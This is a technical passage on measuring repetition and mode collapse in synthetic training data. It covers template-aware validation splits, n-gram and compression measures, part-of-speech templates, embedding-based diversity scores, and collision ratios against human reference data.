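A strong lean like the one in the filter example is therefore possible but shouldn't be assumed. Under Nik Khah and Bahreini's bound, training could push an otherwise neutral judge to pick the more familiar of two texts at most about 55% of the time. At that rate, one round of choosing the better of two would turn a 60/40 split into 62/38, and it would take about twelve rounds to shift the split as far as the 90/50 filter does in two. Developers can measure the lean on their own data by calculating the filter's pass rate separately for each common skeleton, then reading some of the rejected rows to see whether they deserved rejection.

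### When the validation set shares the templates

Developers usually test a trained model on rows they kept out of training. If they choose those rows at random from the same synthetic dataset, the test covers the same skeletons. With 100,000 rows and 1,000 skeletons, every skeleton in a random validation set of 1,000 rows will almost certainly also appear in the training data, in about 99 rows. A good score then shows that the model can put new details into skeletons it was trained on, and validation loss can be as low as training loss.

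This problem is older than synthetic data from language models. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) studied systems that turn English questions into database queries. The usual split put different questions in the training and test sets, but many of the queries appeared in both with only the names changed. To show the effect, they built a system that could only pick a query template from the training set and fill its blanks with words from the question. It was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. They then proposed a split that puts all questions with the same query template on the same side. The slot-filling system fails on this split because it can't write a template it hasn't seen, and the best systems of the time also struggled.

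Larger datasets did not always have more varied queries. WikiSQL, the largest dataset examined, had 80,654 questions, but more than half used a single query pattern. ATIS, a dataset about flights, had only 5,280 questions but used 751 patterns, compared with 488 in WikiSQL.

Keeping each template on one side of a data split may not be enough if several templates came from one source. GSM-Symbolic is a math benchmark whose templates, at three levels of difficulty, all derive from the same 100 questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) first split the templates separately at each level. No template landed on both sides, but in each of 20 random splits, at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions in the first set also had templates in the held-out set at another level. When the study split by original question instead, one of its statistical corrections looked less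 reliable. The equivalent precaution for a synthetic dataset is to keep all rows generated from one seed example, document or topic on the same side.

A validation set from the same source can even favor the narrower of two datasets. *SPARQ* (2025) applied different filters to problems from one generation method. Filtering only for quality gave better results on test problems like the training data, while filtering only for diversity gave better results on unfamiliar ones. A developer who had only the first kind of test would have picked the less varied data. (Filtering for both did best on both tests at nearly every dataset size.)

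Splitting by skeleton tests whether a model can handle skeletons absent from its training set, but it can't test skeletons the teacher never wrote. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove a strong version of this for classifiers. If real data includes regions the synthetic data doesn't cover, and the model is flexible enough, no score calculated from synthetic data can distinguish a good classifier from one that gets nearly everything wrong in those regions. They built an image classifier with an error rate of 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones.

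But they designed that classifier to fail. Across the ordinary models they trained, error on synthetic images and error on real images rose and fell together, so a synthetic validation set usually gives some information about the latter. Finding out how much requires real examples. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) likewise argues that, without a test set from the population of interest, a developer who adds synthetic rows to a small dataset has no empirical basis for deciding whether they helped.

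### Varied wording, repeated ideas

Measuring the whole set avoids the limits of reading and scoring, but the measure still has to capture what repeats, as appvoid objected. In Olmo 3's stories, for example, the wording grew more varied as the meanings converged. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a similar split over time.

One study examined an agent that repeatedly edits the code for training a small model, runs it, and keeps the edit if a score improves. The study measured the variety of the last 20 accepted edits in two ways. Surface diversity was the average edit distance between the code changes, meaning the share of characters that must be altered to turn one change into another. The second measure was the entropy of the edits across nine kinds of change, such as architecture, data or learning-rate schedule.

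On an instruction-tuning task, surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 for the whole run. But between iterations 30 and 300, the entropy over kinds of approach fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats, so the effective number of approaches dropped from 5.8 to 3.3. Both can happen at once because edits that look different as text can be the same kind of change. In logs from another task, pretraining a small model, the agent changed a warm-up period from 200 steps to 240 late in a run, then a decay period, then a learning rate. These edits touch different lines, but they are all small adjustments to the optimizer or its schedule.

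The fall in entropy doesn't seem to depend on how He and colleagues defined their categories. They fixed the categories using logs from other systems before starting their own runs. Entropy also fell by a similar amount, from 1.72 to 1.21 nats, in 300 edits that three people labeled by hand. The agent wasn't simply settling on the best methods either, since less than half of its improvement on the instruction-tuning score carried over to separate tests.

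The study is a limited analogy for datasets. The agent could see its earlier successes and build on them, and the loop kept only edits that raised the score. Rows drawn independently from a fixed prompt have no such feedback, so the study doesn't predict how fast a dataset would narrow, or whether it would narrow at all. The measurement problem still applies to datasets, because text can stay equally varied by edit distance while the ideas behind it become fewer.

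*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) reports the same mismatch in actual training data, where one model writes math questions and another learns by solving them. An existing method penalized the question writer for sharing word sequences with other questions in the same batch. The penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety, but the questions increasingly required the same reasoning and increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can share few words with one about cars and wheels but be solved the same way.

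Li and colleagues compared questions by their solutions instead of their wording. A model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, and training penalizes questions whose programs resemble those of other questions, including ones from earlier rounds. After three rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, average math accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 49.1% for the existing method. The new method also reused some old questions in training, so the gain may not come entirely from the better measure of variety.

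The second user in the Hugging Face exchange eventually suggested that a person read 50 rows to decide which kind of repetition matters and which measure responds to it, and that a script then apply that measure to the first 1,000 rows before anyone pays for the other 99,000. Fifty rows are too few to rule out moderate collapse. If the outputs came from 1,000 equally common skeletons, 50 rows would contain only 1.2 matching pairs on average. A count over 1,000 rows is much more sensitive, since it would find about 632 distinct skeletons, compared with 1,000 in a fully varied batch.

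## Measuring repeated wording and sentence structure

The cheapest measures of repetition compare words or word classes, and most take only seconds on 1,000 rows. It makes sense to start with duplicates, which are the easiest to find, and end with part-of-speech templates, which can catch rows that share a grammar but hardly any words. These three sentences are a useful test:

- The old baker lost a small key in the harbor.
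- A young pilot found the heavy radio near a village.
- This quiet nurse hid another foreign coin under that bridge.

All three have the same grammar, but "the" and "a" are the only words that appear in more than one of them.

### Exact and near duplicates

The exact-duplicate rate is the share of rows that are surplus copies, $1 - \text{unique rows}/\text{all rows}$, after lowercasing and removing punctuation. It catches only verbatim repeats and depends heavily on sample size, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows. The story-opening generator described earlier should produce less than one identical pair in 1,000 rows but about 2,700 in 100,000.

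Near-duplicate counts usually use Jaccard similarity, which divides the word sequences that two rows share by all the different sequences in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two of the suitcase openings have 13 three-word sequences each and share nine of them, so $J = 9/17 = 0.53$. A script that flags pairs above 0.5 would catch them, but raising the threshold to 0.8 would miss them. In longer texts, a shared opening sentence makes up less of the total, so the similarity falls. The baker, pilot and nurse sentences share no three-word sequences, so their similarity is 0 and the script would miss them at any threshold.

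### Distinct-n and its length correction

Distinct-n is the share of n-word sequences (n-grams) that are different from one another:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

The three test sentences have 30 words in total. "The" and "a" appear three times each and nothing else repeats, so there are 26 different words and distinct-1 is 26/30 = 0.87. Each sentence has nine two-word sequences, and all 27 are different, so distinct-2 is 1, the maximum. Distinct-n is much better at detecting stock phrases, and the four suitcase rows score only 0.48 on distinct-3.

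Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep recurring while new ones run out. To correct for this, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). They divide the number of different words, $N$, by the number expected if all $C$ words came at random from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words. One draw misses a given word with probability $(V-1)/V$, and $C$ draws all miss it with that probability to the power $C$, so

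$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^C\right]}$$

They recommend a common vocabulary size such as 30,522, that of the language model BERT. For the 30-word example, the correction changes almost nothing. The next table shows what happens in larger samples from a source that uses 3,000 words equally often:

| Words sampled | Different words | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
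| 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 2,893 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

EAD drops by almost 90% before leveling off, even though the source never changes, so comparisons still require samples of equal size. Liu and colleagues found that EAD held steady across text lengths on film subtitles and Reddit posts but declined on Twitter. The correction also somewhat improved agreement with human ratings of ten dialogue systems, raising the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

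Karouzos and colleagues average EAD over sequences of one to five tokens, take $V$ from the model's tokenizer, and cap the result at 1. This is reasonable for the 16 answers per prompt they compare. But a large dataset can easily contain more than $V$ different five-token sequences, so the average can reach the cap even if the data is repetitive.

### Self-BLEU

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's one- to four-word sequences also appear in reference texts. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalizes texts that are shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each text $d$ in a dataset $D$ with the other texts as references, then averages:

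$$\text{Self-BLEU}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \text{BLEU}(d,\; D \setminus \{d\})$$

Higher values mean more shared wording. Unlike distinct-n, self-BLEU isn't raised by a phrase that recurs only within one text. It misses paraphrase and shared grammar, and the three test sentences score 0 because they have no two-word sequence in common. (Some software smooths the zeros and would report a small positive number.)

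Under this formula, each added row is one more text that the others can match, so scores from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. Some software averages BLEU over pairs of texts instead. That removes most of the dependence on sample size, but moderate collapse then raises the score only slightly. If a dataset has 1,000 equally common skeletons, only one pair in 1,000 matches. Either way, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rows. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which introduces the `diversity` software package, estimates that self-BLEU and similar scores would take 48 to 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions.

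A low self-BLEU is easy to overinterpret. In *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy*, Iglesias, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2026) had three models write short psychiatric reports in Spanish. Qwen 3.5 had a self-BLEU of 0.120 and a type-token ratio (another name for distinct-1) of 0.991, from which they concluded that it had avoided mode collapse. But they gave no scores for the real reports for comparison, and those average only 48 characters, so they contain few four-word sequences that could match. The 0.991 almost certainly comes from scoring each report separately, since hundreds of Spanish reports pooled together would keep repeating words like "de". When reports are scored separately, one that never uses a word twice scores 1 even if all the others are identical to it.

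### Compression ratio

Compression software such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. The more a dataset repeats itself, the smaller the compressed file, so the ratio

$$\text{CR}(D) = \frac{\text{size of all texts joined together}}{\text{size after compression}}$$

rises with repetition. Some papers, including *SPA* (2026), define the score so that lower values mean more repetition, so it is worth checking the direction before comparing numbers. The ratio takes seconds to compute and correlates strongly with most other word-sequence scores, which makes it a good first summary. It can't tell repetition within a text from repetition between texts, and it can't show which phrases recur.

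Text length also affects measured repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares sets of instructions for training assistants. Open Assistant scored as more repetitive than Dolly at full length (2.9 against 2.6) but less repetitive once the texts were cut to a common length (2.4 against 2.8). Unnatural Instructions, which is mostly model-written, scored as the most repetitive set in both comparisons, with 4.2 at full length and 6.0 at the common length.

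gzip also looks back only 32 kilobytes, or about 400 rows of 80 characters. If a dataset has 1,000 equally common skeletons, a row has only about a one-in-three chance of finding its own skeleton within that window. Sorting the rows would put similar ones together and raise the score, so rows should be shuffled first. A compressor with a longer memory would catch more.

### Part-of-speech templates

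Chantal Shaib, Yanai Elazar, Junyi Jessy Li and Byron Wallace introduced syntactic templates in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. These are the recurring part-of-speech sequences mentioned earlier, with $\tau$ as the minimum number of occurrences. The team's procedure has four steps:

1. Tag every word automatically, using the 36 tags of the Penn Treebank (a standard annotated collection of English).
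2. Count every sequence of $n$ consecutive tags, for $n$ from 4 to 8.
3. Keep the 100 most frequent sequences. In their movie-review data, the rarest of these appeared four times.
4. Find the passages that match each one, so that a person can read them.

The three test sentences have identical tags:

| DT | JJ | NN | VBD | DT | JJ | NN | IN | DT | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | old | baker | lost | a | small | key | in | the | harbor |
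| A | young | pilot | found | the | heavy | radio | near | a | village |
| This | quiet | nurse | hid | another | foreign | coin | under | that | bridge |

DT is a determiner, JJ an adjective, NN a singular noun, VBD a past-tense verb and IN a preposition. A sentence with ten tags contains five overlapping six-tag sequences, here running from DT JJ NN VBD DT JJ to DT JJ NN IN DT NN. Each appears once per sentence, so all five are templates when $\tau = 3$.

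Shaib's team then calculates three numbers. The *template rate* is the share of texts with at least one template, here 3/3 = 100%. *Templates per token* is the average number of templates per text divided by the average number of words, here 5/10 = 0.5. *CR-POS* is the compression ratio of the tags instead of the words. It is higher than the ordinary ratio even for varied text, because there are fewer different tags than different words. Human-written news summaries score 2.3 on words and 5.3 on tags.

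Comparing tags misses the similarity between two stories with the same plot but different grammar. Detecting that similarity requires embedding-based measures. A single extra adjective also breaks a match. Many of the templates that are found are ordinary English that no one would want to remove. Because step 3 always returns 100 sequences (if the corpus has that many), even a very varied dataset will have some templates. A fixed $\tau$ has a related problem because sequences reach it more easily in a larger corpus.

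Text length affects the template rate most of all. If a six-tag template has a 1% chance of starting at each possible position, a 25-word text (20 positions) has an 18% chance of containing one, and a 194-word text (189 positions) has an 85% chance.

### What Shaib's team found

Much of the 2024 study used OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. When OLMo-7B wrote from the instructions behind Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset of textbooks, stories and blog posts, 99.1% of its texts contained a six-tag template. When it continued passages from Dolma, its pretraining data, 82.6% did. The texts written from the Cosmopedia instructions were also longer, averaging 768 words compared with 483. They had only slightly more templates per token (0.014 compared with 0.012), so most of the gap in templates per text comes from length.

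Temperature made little difference when OLMo summarized movie reviews. At four settings from 0.8 to 0.95, the template rate stayed between 96.6% and 97.4%. A rate that close to 100% has little room to change, but CR-POS barely changed either, falling from 6.26 to 6.14, compared with 5.31 for the human summaries. Adding "and be creative" to the prompt changed the template rate of nine models by less than three percentage points, and raised it for some.

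The comparison with human summaries is weaker than it first appears:

| Task | Average words, human / models | Template rate, human / models | Templates per token, human / models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 25 / 93–204 | 46% / 89–100% | 0.040 / 0.041–0.151 |
| Medical evidence | 74 / 70–561 | 83% / 67–100% | 0.049 / 0.011–0.052 |
| News | 58 / 133–177 | 36% / 83–97% | 0.013 / 0.024–0.042 |

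On news, every model used templates at nearly twice the human density or more. On movie reviews, three of the nine models were within 10% of the human density. On reviews of medical evidence, seven were below it, because people also write those to a formula.

The team also looked for OLMo's templates in its pretraining data. About three-quarters of the templates were among the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a 10-billion-token sample, compared with about a third of the other sequences they checked. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, the model already predicted text matching the templates more easily than other text. The team concludes that the model learned the templates in pretraining. That seems right for the grammar, but a sequence that is frequent in OLMo's output is likely to be frequent in English generally, so the overlap doesn't explain why a model overuses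 it.

Models can pick up specific phrases after pretraining. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "testament to" is rare or absent in base models but common in instruction-tuned models from several companies, and suggests that the phrase spread through synthetic training data.

### Repetition in newer models

The models in the 2024 study, including OLMo-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, and most newer measurements count different things. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to October 2026 and finds few comparable measurements of the latest releases.

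The broadest recent test is *SlopBench*, by Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), who work for a company that makes an AI email client. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, 112 writing tasks and sampled each task up to ten times. For each task, they measured the share of a model's answers that began with the most common five-word opening, then rescaled the average so that 0 means no repetition and 100 means every answer opens the same way. Scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large. When a task has ten answers, these scores mean that about three of DeepSeek's answers and nine of Mistral's share an opening.

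Some of this repetition is correct email practice, such as greeting the recipient by name. But removing greetings and headings lowered Mistral Large's score only to 90.0. Repetition also depends on the prompt. On one email task, 78% of answers across all the models began with the same five words, compared with a median of 20% across tasks.

Roongta and colleagues also measured vocabulary with MTLD, roughly the number of words a text runs before its share of different words drops below a fixed level. All 18 models scored higher than the human texts in all four kinds of writing. Differences in text length may explain part of the gap, but the models also scored higher on email, where lengths were similar. Mistral Large had average vocabulary diversity for a model despite its repeated openings, so a high MTLD score isn't evidence that a model avoids templates.

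In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) parsed the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles and paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines, then compared their grammar. The human paragraphs used the most varied constructions, and newer instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and a later Mistral) used less varied ones than base models from 2023. About 32% of the human sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 1–4% for the newer models. Different prompts could account for some of the difference, because the base models continued the text while the newer models were told to write a paragraph of several sentences.

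Several studies count particular phrases or constructions:

- In stories, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that the most common four-word opener accounted for 2.7–4.4% of openings at the median model and 22% at the most repetitive one.
- For Mandarin, *Not X, but When* (2026) found that models use "not X but Y" more densely than people do. The contrast did real work in 46% of the model examples, compared with 64% of the human ones, though there were only 33 human examples.
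- In English, Roongta and colleagues found that the median model used this construction no more than people did in email, workplace chat and social posts. "Delve" was no longer overused either.
- Em dashes were far more common in model text than in their human texts, which all predate ChatGPT. Yet Gude and colleagues found that GPT-4o used very few in news paragraphs.

A fixed list of suspicious phrases goes out of date and may be wrong for a given model or genre. Some habits also don't involve common phrases. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that most frontier models overuse rare word sequences, which a list of the 100 most frequent sequences would miss.

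### Setting a threshold

Whether a score on these measures is bad depends on the task, so the threshold should come from human text written for the same task. A template rate of 83% is no higher than that of human-written medical summaries, but it is well above the 36% for human-written news summaries.

The two sets must also match in text length and number of texts. *SPA* matches length by discarding texts under 100 words and cutting the rest to exactly 100. Cutting hides any repetition in the endings, so the last 100 words are worth scoring too. To match the size of a synthetic set with 1,000 rows, a developer with 5,000 human texts could draw 1,000 at random, score the sample, and repeat this 200 times. A reasonable limit for the synthetic set is the score that only 5% of the samples exceed. Each draw should be without replacement, because picking the same text twice would add a duplicate.

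To identify the phrases responsible, *Antislop* (2025) ranks words and short phrases by how much more often a model uses them than people do. Ranking by raw frequency would mostly return ordinary English. The same comparison works for part-of-speech templates. For any pattern, Wu, Li and colleagues recommend finding candidates in one sample and counting them in another. The most frequent sequences in a sample are frequent partly by chance, so counting them in the same sample exaggerates the gap with human text.

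A person still has to read the matches to separate clichés from genre conventions. Reviewers for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* checked 80 candidate openers and judged 94% to be real clichés. The rest were conventions such as "once upon a time", which may well belong in a dataset of fairy tales.

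## Measuring repeated meaning against a human reference

Measures of repeated meaning usually compare embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector of several hundred numbers or more, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Pairwise distance, clusters and the Vendi score

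The most common measure is mean pairwise distance, the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. It is easy to calculate but barely reacts to losses in a varied dataset. Suppose a large dataset has $k$ equally common templates, with a similarity of 1 between rows that share a template and 0 between all others. A random pair shares a template with probability $1/k$, so the mean distance is $1 - 1/k$:

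| Equally common templates | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

A dataset that lost 900 of its 1,000 templates would score less than 1% lower.

Another option is to group nearby vectors into clusters, treat each cluster as a kind, and calculate the effective number of kinds from the cluster sizes. The result depends on how many clusters the user asks for, or how close two texts must be to share a cluster. Some datasets also have no clear clusters. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) tried three common clustering methods on embeddings of synthetic math problems, and none worked well.

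The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, gives an effective number without clusters. For $n$ texts, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fill an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every text to every text, including itself.
2. Divide every entry by $n$.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result. With a suitable similarity measure, such as cosine similarity, they are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares.
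4. Calculate their entropy in nats and raise $e$ to that power:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(\sum_i \lambda_i \ln\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 items are blue diamonds and 10 are yellow squares, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. After step 2, the entries are 0.01 within groups and 0 elsewhere. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with a 1 for each diamond and a 0 for each square turns each 1 into 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and leaves each 0 at 0, so 0.9 is an eigenvalue. The same calculation for the squares gives 0.1, and the other 98 eigenvalues are 0. The entropy is $0.9\ln(1/0.9) + 0.1\ln(1/0.1) = 0.325$ nats, and the Vendi score is $e^{0.325} = 1.38$.

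The collision-based effective number is one divided by the chance that two random draws match. For the 90/10 split, it is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.22, which is lower than the entropy-based number. For the story openings split 700/200/100, it is 1/0.54 = 1.85, compared with 2.2 from entropy.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of effective numbers that includes the collision-based one, $1/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. This version can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because the sum of their squares equals the average squared similarity over all pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself.

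Counting each row as a match with itself inflates the match rate in small samples. If 10 openings split 7/2/1, summing the squared shares gives 0.54, but only 44 of the 90 ordered pairs of different rows match, or 0.49. The second figure is the better estimate of how often two new openings would match.

Unlike ordinary entropy, the Vendi score accounts for similarity between kinds. If half the rows say "one suitcase" and half say "a single suitcase", with a similarity of 0.95 between them, the eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.025, and the Vendi score is 1.12 instead of 2.

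In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied how many topics a set covered, how evenly it covered them, and how different the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, graph entropy did best, averaging a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order. The Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

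### Why a diversity score needs a target

None of these scores shows how much variety a dataset should have. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a survey question and 20% answer no. A model that says yes half the time gives more varied answers than the people it is meant to represent, so it represents them inaccurately. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.68, and two of the model's answers agree with probability 0.5. The collision ratio introduced earlier is 0.5/0.68 = 0.74, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too varied.

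The same error can occur in synthetic data. If human textbooks state most exercises plainly, a dataset that gives every exercise a different elaborate setting imitates them poorly, even though its Vendi score would be higher than theirs.

A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model's answers match the human reference. If people answer yes 80% of the time and a model answers no 80% of the time, both have a collision probability of 0.68, so the ratio is 1 even though the answers are reversed. The ratio can show that outputs vary too much or too little, but someone still has to check whether the common outputs are the right ones.

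Two long outputs almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a similarity score between 0 and 1. The collision probability then becomes the expected similarity of two responses to the same prompt.

### A close copy of a narrow source is also narrow

Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model can't fit a distribution closely while having a very different amount of variety. For a target distribution $p$ and a model $q$, with collision probabilities $C(p)$ and $C(q)$,

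$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The KL divergence here is the model's average loss on whole responses from the target, in nats, minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve on them. The proof is short:

1. Draw two independent responses from $p$, and two from $q$. Each collision probability is the average of the same score over such pairs, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (or a similarity in between).
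2. Because the score stays between 0 and 1, its two averages can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs. This distance is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence.
4. The KL divergence between pairs of independent draws is twice the divergence between single draws. The 2 cancels the half, which leaves $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$.

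For example, if the target splits its openings 70/20/10 and the model splits them 80/15/5, the collision probabilities are 0.54 and 0.665, a gap of 0.125. The KL divergence is 0.033 nats, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 0.18.

If the target is a collapsed teacher model, a student that imitates it very well must be collapsed too. Suppose the teacher has the 70/20/10 split, while two human writers would share a skeleton with probability 0.27. If the student's KL divergence from the teacher is 0.01 nats, its collision probability must be within 0.1 of the teacher's 0.54, so between 0.44 and 0.64. Its collision ratio against the human writers is then at least 0.44/0.27 = 1.6. To match the human writers' variety, the student would need a KL divergence from the teacher of at least (0.54 − 0.27)² = 0.073 nats.

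The guarantee weakens quickly with length because the divergence adds up over tokens. If a student diverges from its teacher by an average of 0.001 nats per token, the total over a 20-token opening is 0.02 nats, which limits the gap to 0.14. Over a 500-token story, the total is 0.5 nats and the limit is 0.71, which rules out very little. Above one nat, the theorem gives no useful limit, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A developer can get a more useful limit by applying the theorem to the shares of the skeletons rather than to whole texts, because ignoring the details cannot increase the divergence.

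A low validation loss isn't a small divergence, either. Part of the loss comes from the target's own unpredictability, which is usually unknown.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on three opinion surveys to test whether more human data brings the variety of a model's answers closer to the human level. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, asked a survey question, and listed the possible answers. For every group with at least 60 respondents, they compared how often two people gave the same answer and how often two of the model's answers would match.

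They then fine-tuned the same models on accepted Python solutions from CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest entries. They scored the similarity of two programs by how many edits it takes to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, ignoring variable names, comments and formatting. Two solutions to a simple divisibility problem differed by two edits across trees of 34 nodes each, so their similarity was 1 − 2/68 = 0.97.

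The table gives median collision ratios before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all the data. The survey columns show the range across the three surveys.

| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | CodeNet, before | CodeNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
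| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

After roughly 3,000 training examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the human level. The models also learned which answers were common, since the median total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The final median ratios were still between 1.01 and 1.05 when compared against respondents whose answers the models had not trained on.

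The evidence from code is weaker because the comparison covers only programs that Python can parse. Before fine-tuning, just 13.5% of Qwen 3.5 4B's outputs could be parsed, possibly because its default settings made it write out its reasoning first. The model's ratio of 0.84 is therefore based on a small and perhaps unusual part of its output.

These experiments are evidence against the claim that fine-tuning inherently causes collapse. With enough data, supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the variety of whatever it trains on. Training on human answers made these collapsed models more varied, and training a varied model on a narrow teacher's answers should make it collapse. Olmo 3's Think models, fine-tuned on data from only two teachers, may be an example of such a collapse.

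Too little data can still do harm. Qwen 3.5 2B started with a ratio of 0.99 on one survey and rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues explain such movements by splitting the expected ratio into parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance} + \text{squared bias} + \text{alignment}}{C(p)}$$

Variance is how much the fitted probabilities change from one training run to another, and it always raises the ratio. If the true split is 50/50 and half the runs produce 60/40 and the other half 40/60, the runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of the true 0.5.

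Bias is the error that remains after averaging over runs. Its square also raises the ratio, but the alignment term can outweigh it. That term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers. For example, if the true split is 80/20 and every run learns 70/30, squared bias adds 0.02 and alignment subtracts 0.12, so the collision probability falls from 0.68 to 0.58 and the ratio is about 0.85. To check that models can err in both directions, the team trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. The models had too much spread in some settings and too little in others.

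More data won't remove a gap that comes from the training objective itself, such as the reward-tilted target of preference training described earlier.

### Separating variety from resemblance

A dataset can differ from its reference because it covers too few kinds of text or because its texts are of the wrong kind altogether. Wang and colleagues score these two faults separately using three distances between embeddings:

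- $N$ is the average distance from each text in the dataset to the nearest reference text.
- $W$ is the average distance in the cheapest matching that gives every reference text its full share of the dataset.
- $\kappa$ is the average distance between two random reference texts, which sets the scale.

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa} \qquad\qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

Suppose half the reference openings use the suitcase skeleton and half use the bookshop skeleton, with a distance of 1 between the two kinds and 0 within each. Then $\kappa = 0.5$. A dataset with only suitcase openings has $N = 0$, because every row has an identical neighbor in the reference, so its fidelity is 1. But half its rows must be matched with bookshop openings, so $W = 0.5$ and its diversity is $e^{-1} = 0.37$. If the dataset is split 70/30 between the two skeletons, only a fifth of its rows must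 be matched with the other kind, so $W = 0.2$ and its diversity rises to $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$.

Wang and colleagues first checked the scores on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers with known topics. Diversity rose in all ten collections as they added topics, while fidelity mostly stayed flat. They then built seven synthetic versions of the GSM8K math training set, all about the same size. For each version, GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrote a small share of the original problems, from 0.1% to 10%, until the set was full. At 0.1%, the dataset consisted of variations on about seven problems.

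A small Llama model fine-tuned on each version did better on GSM8K's test problems when the diversity score was higher, with a correlation of 0.973. Fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. But there were only seven datasets, and they differed by design only in the share of original problems, so any number that rises with that share would also correlate with accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the score can be used to choose between datasets made by different methods. It is good evidence that repetition of this kind harms a student model. A dataset with one rewrite of every original problem produced a better student than the human-written originals did, so the model-written text itself wasn't the problem.

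That experiment used this fully varied synthetic set as its reference. Comparing with the original GSM8K would have mixed differences in problem structure with differences between GPT-4.1's style and a human writer's. Anyone with a human reference can avoid this problem by having the generator rewrite each human text once. The rewritten reference will lack anything the generator can't write, so the original is still useful for checking coverage.

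### Near-duplicates and repeated claims

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) measures how far apart a dataset's texts are by merging them into groups. Each text starts as its own group, and groups merge as the allowed distance between them grows, until only one remains. The basic PLDiv score is a quarter of the sum of the squared distances at which groups merge.

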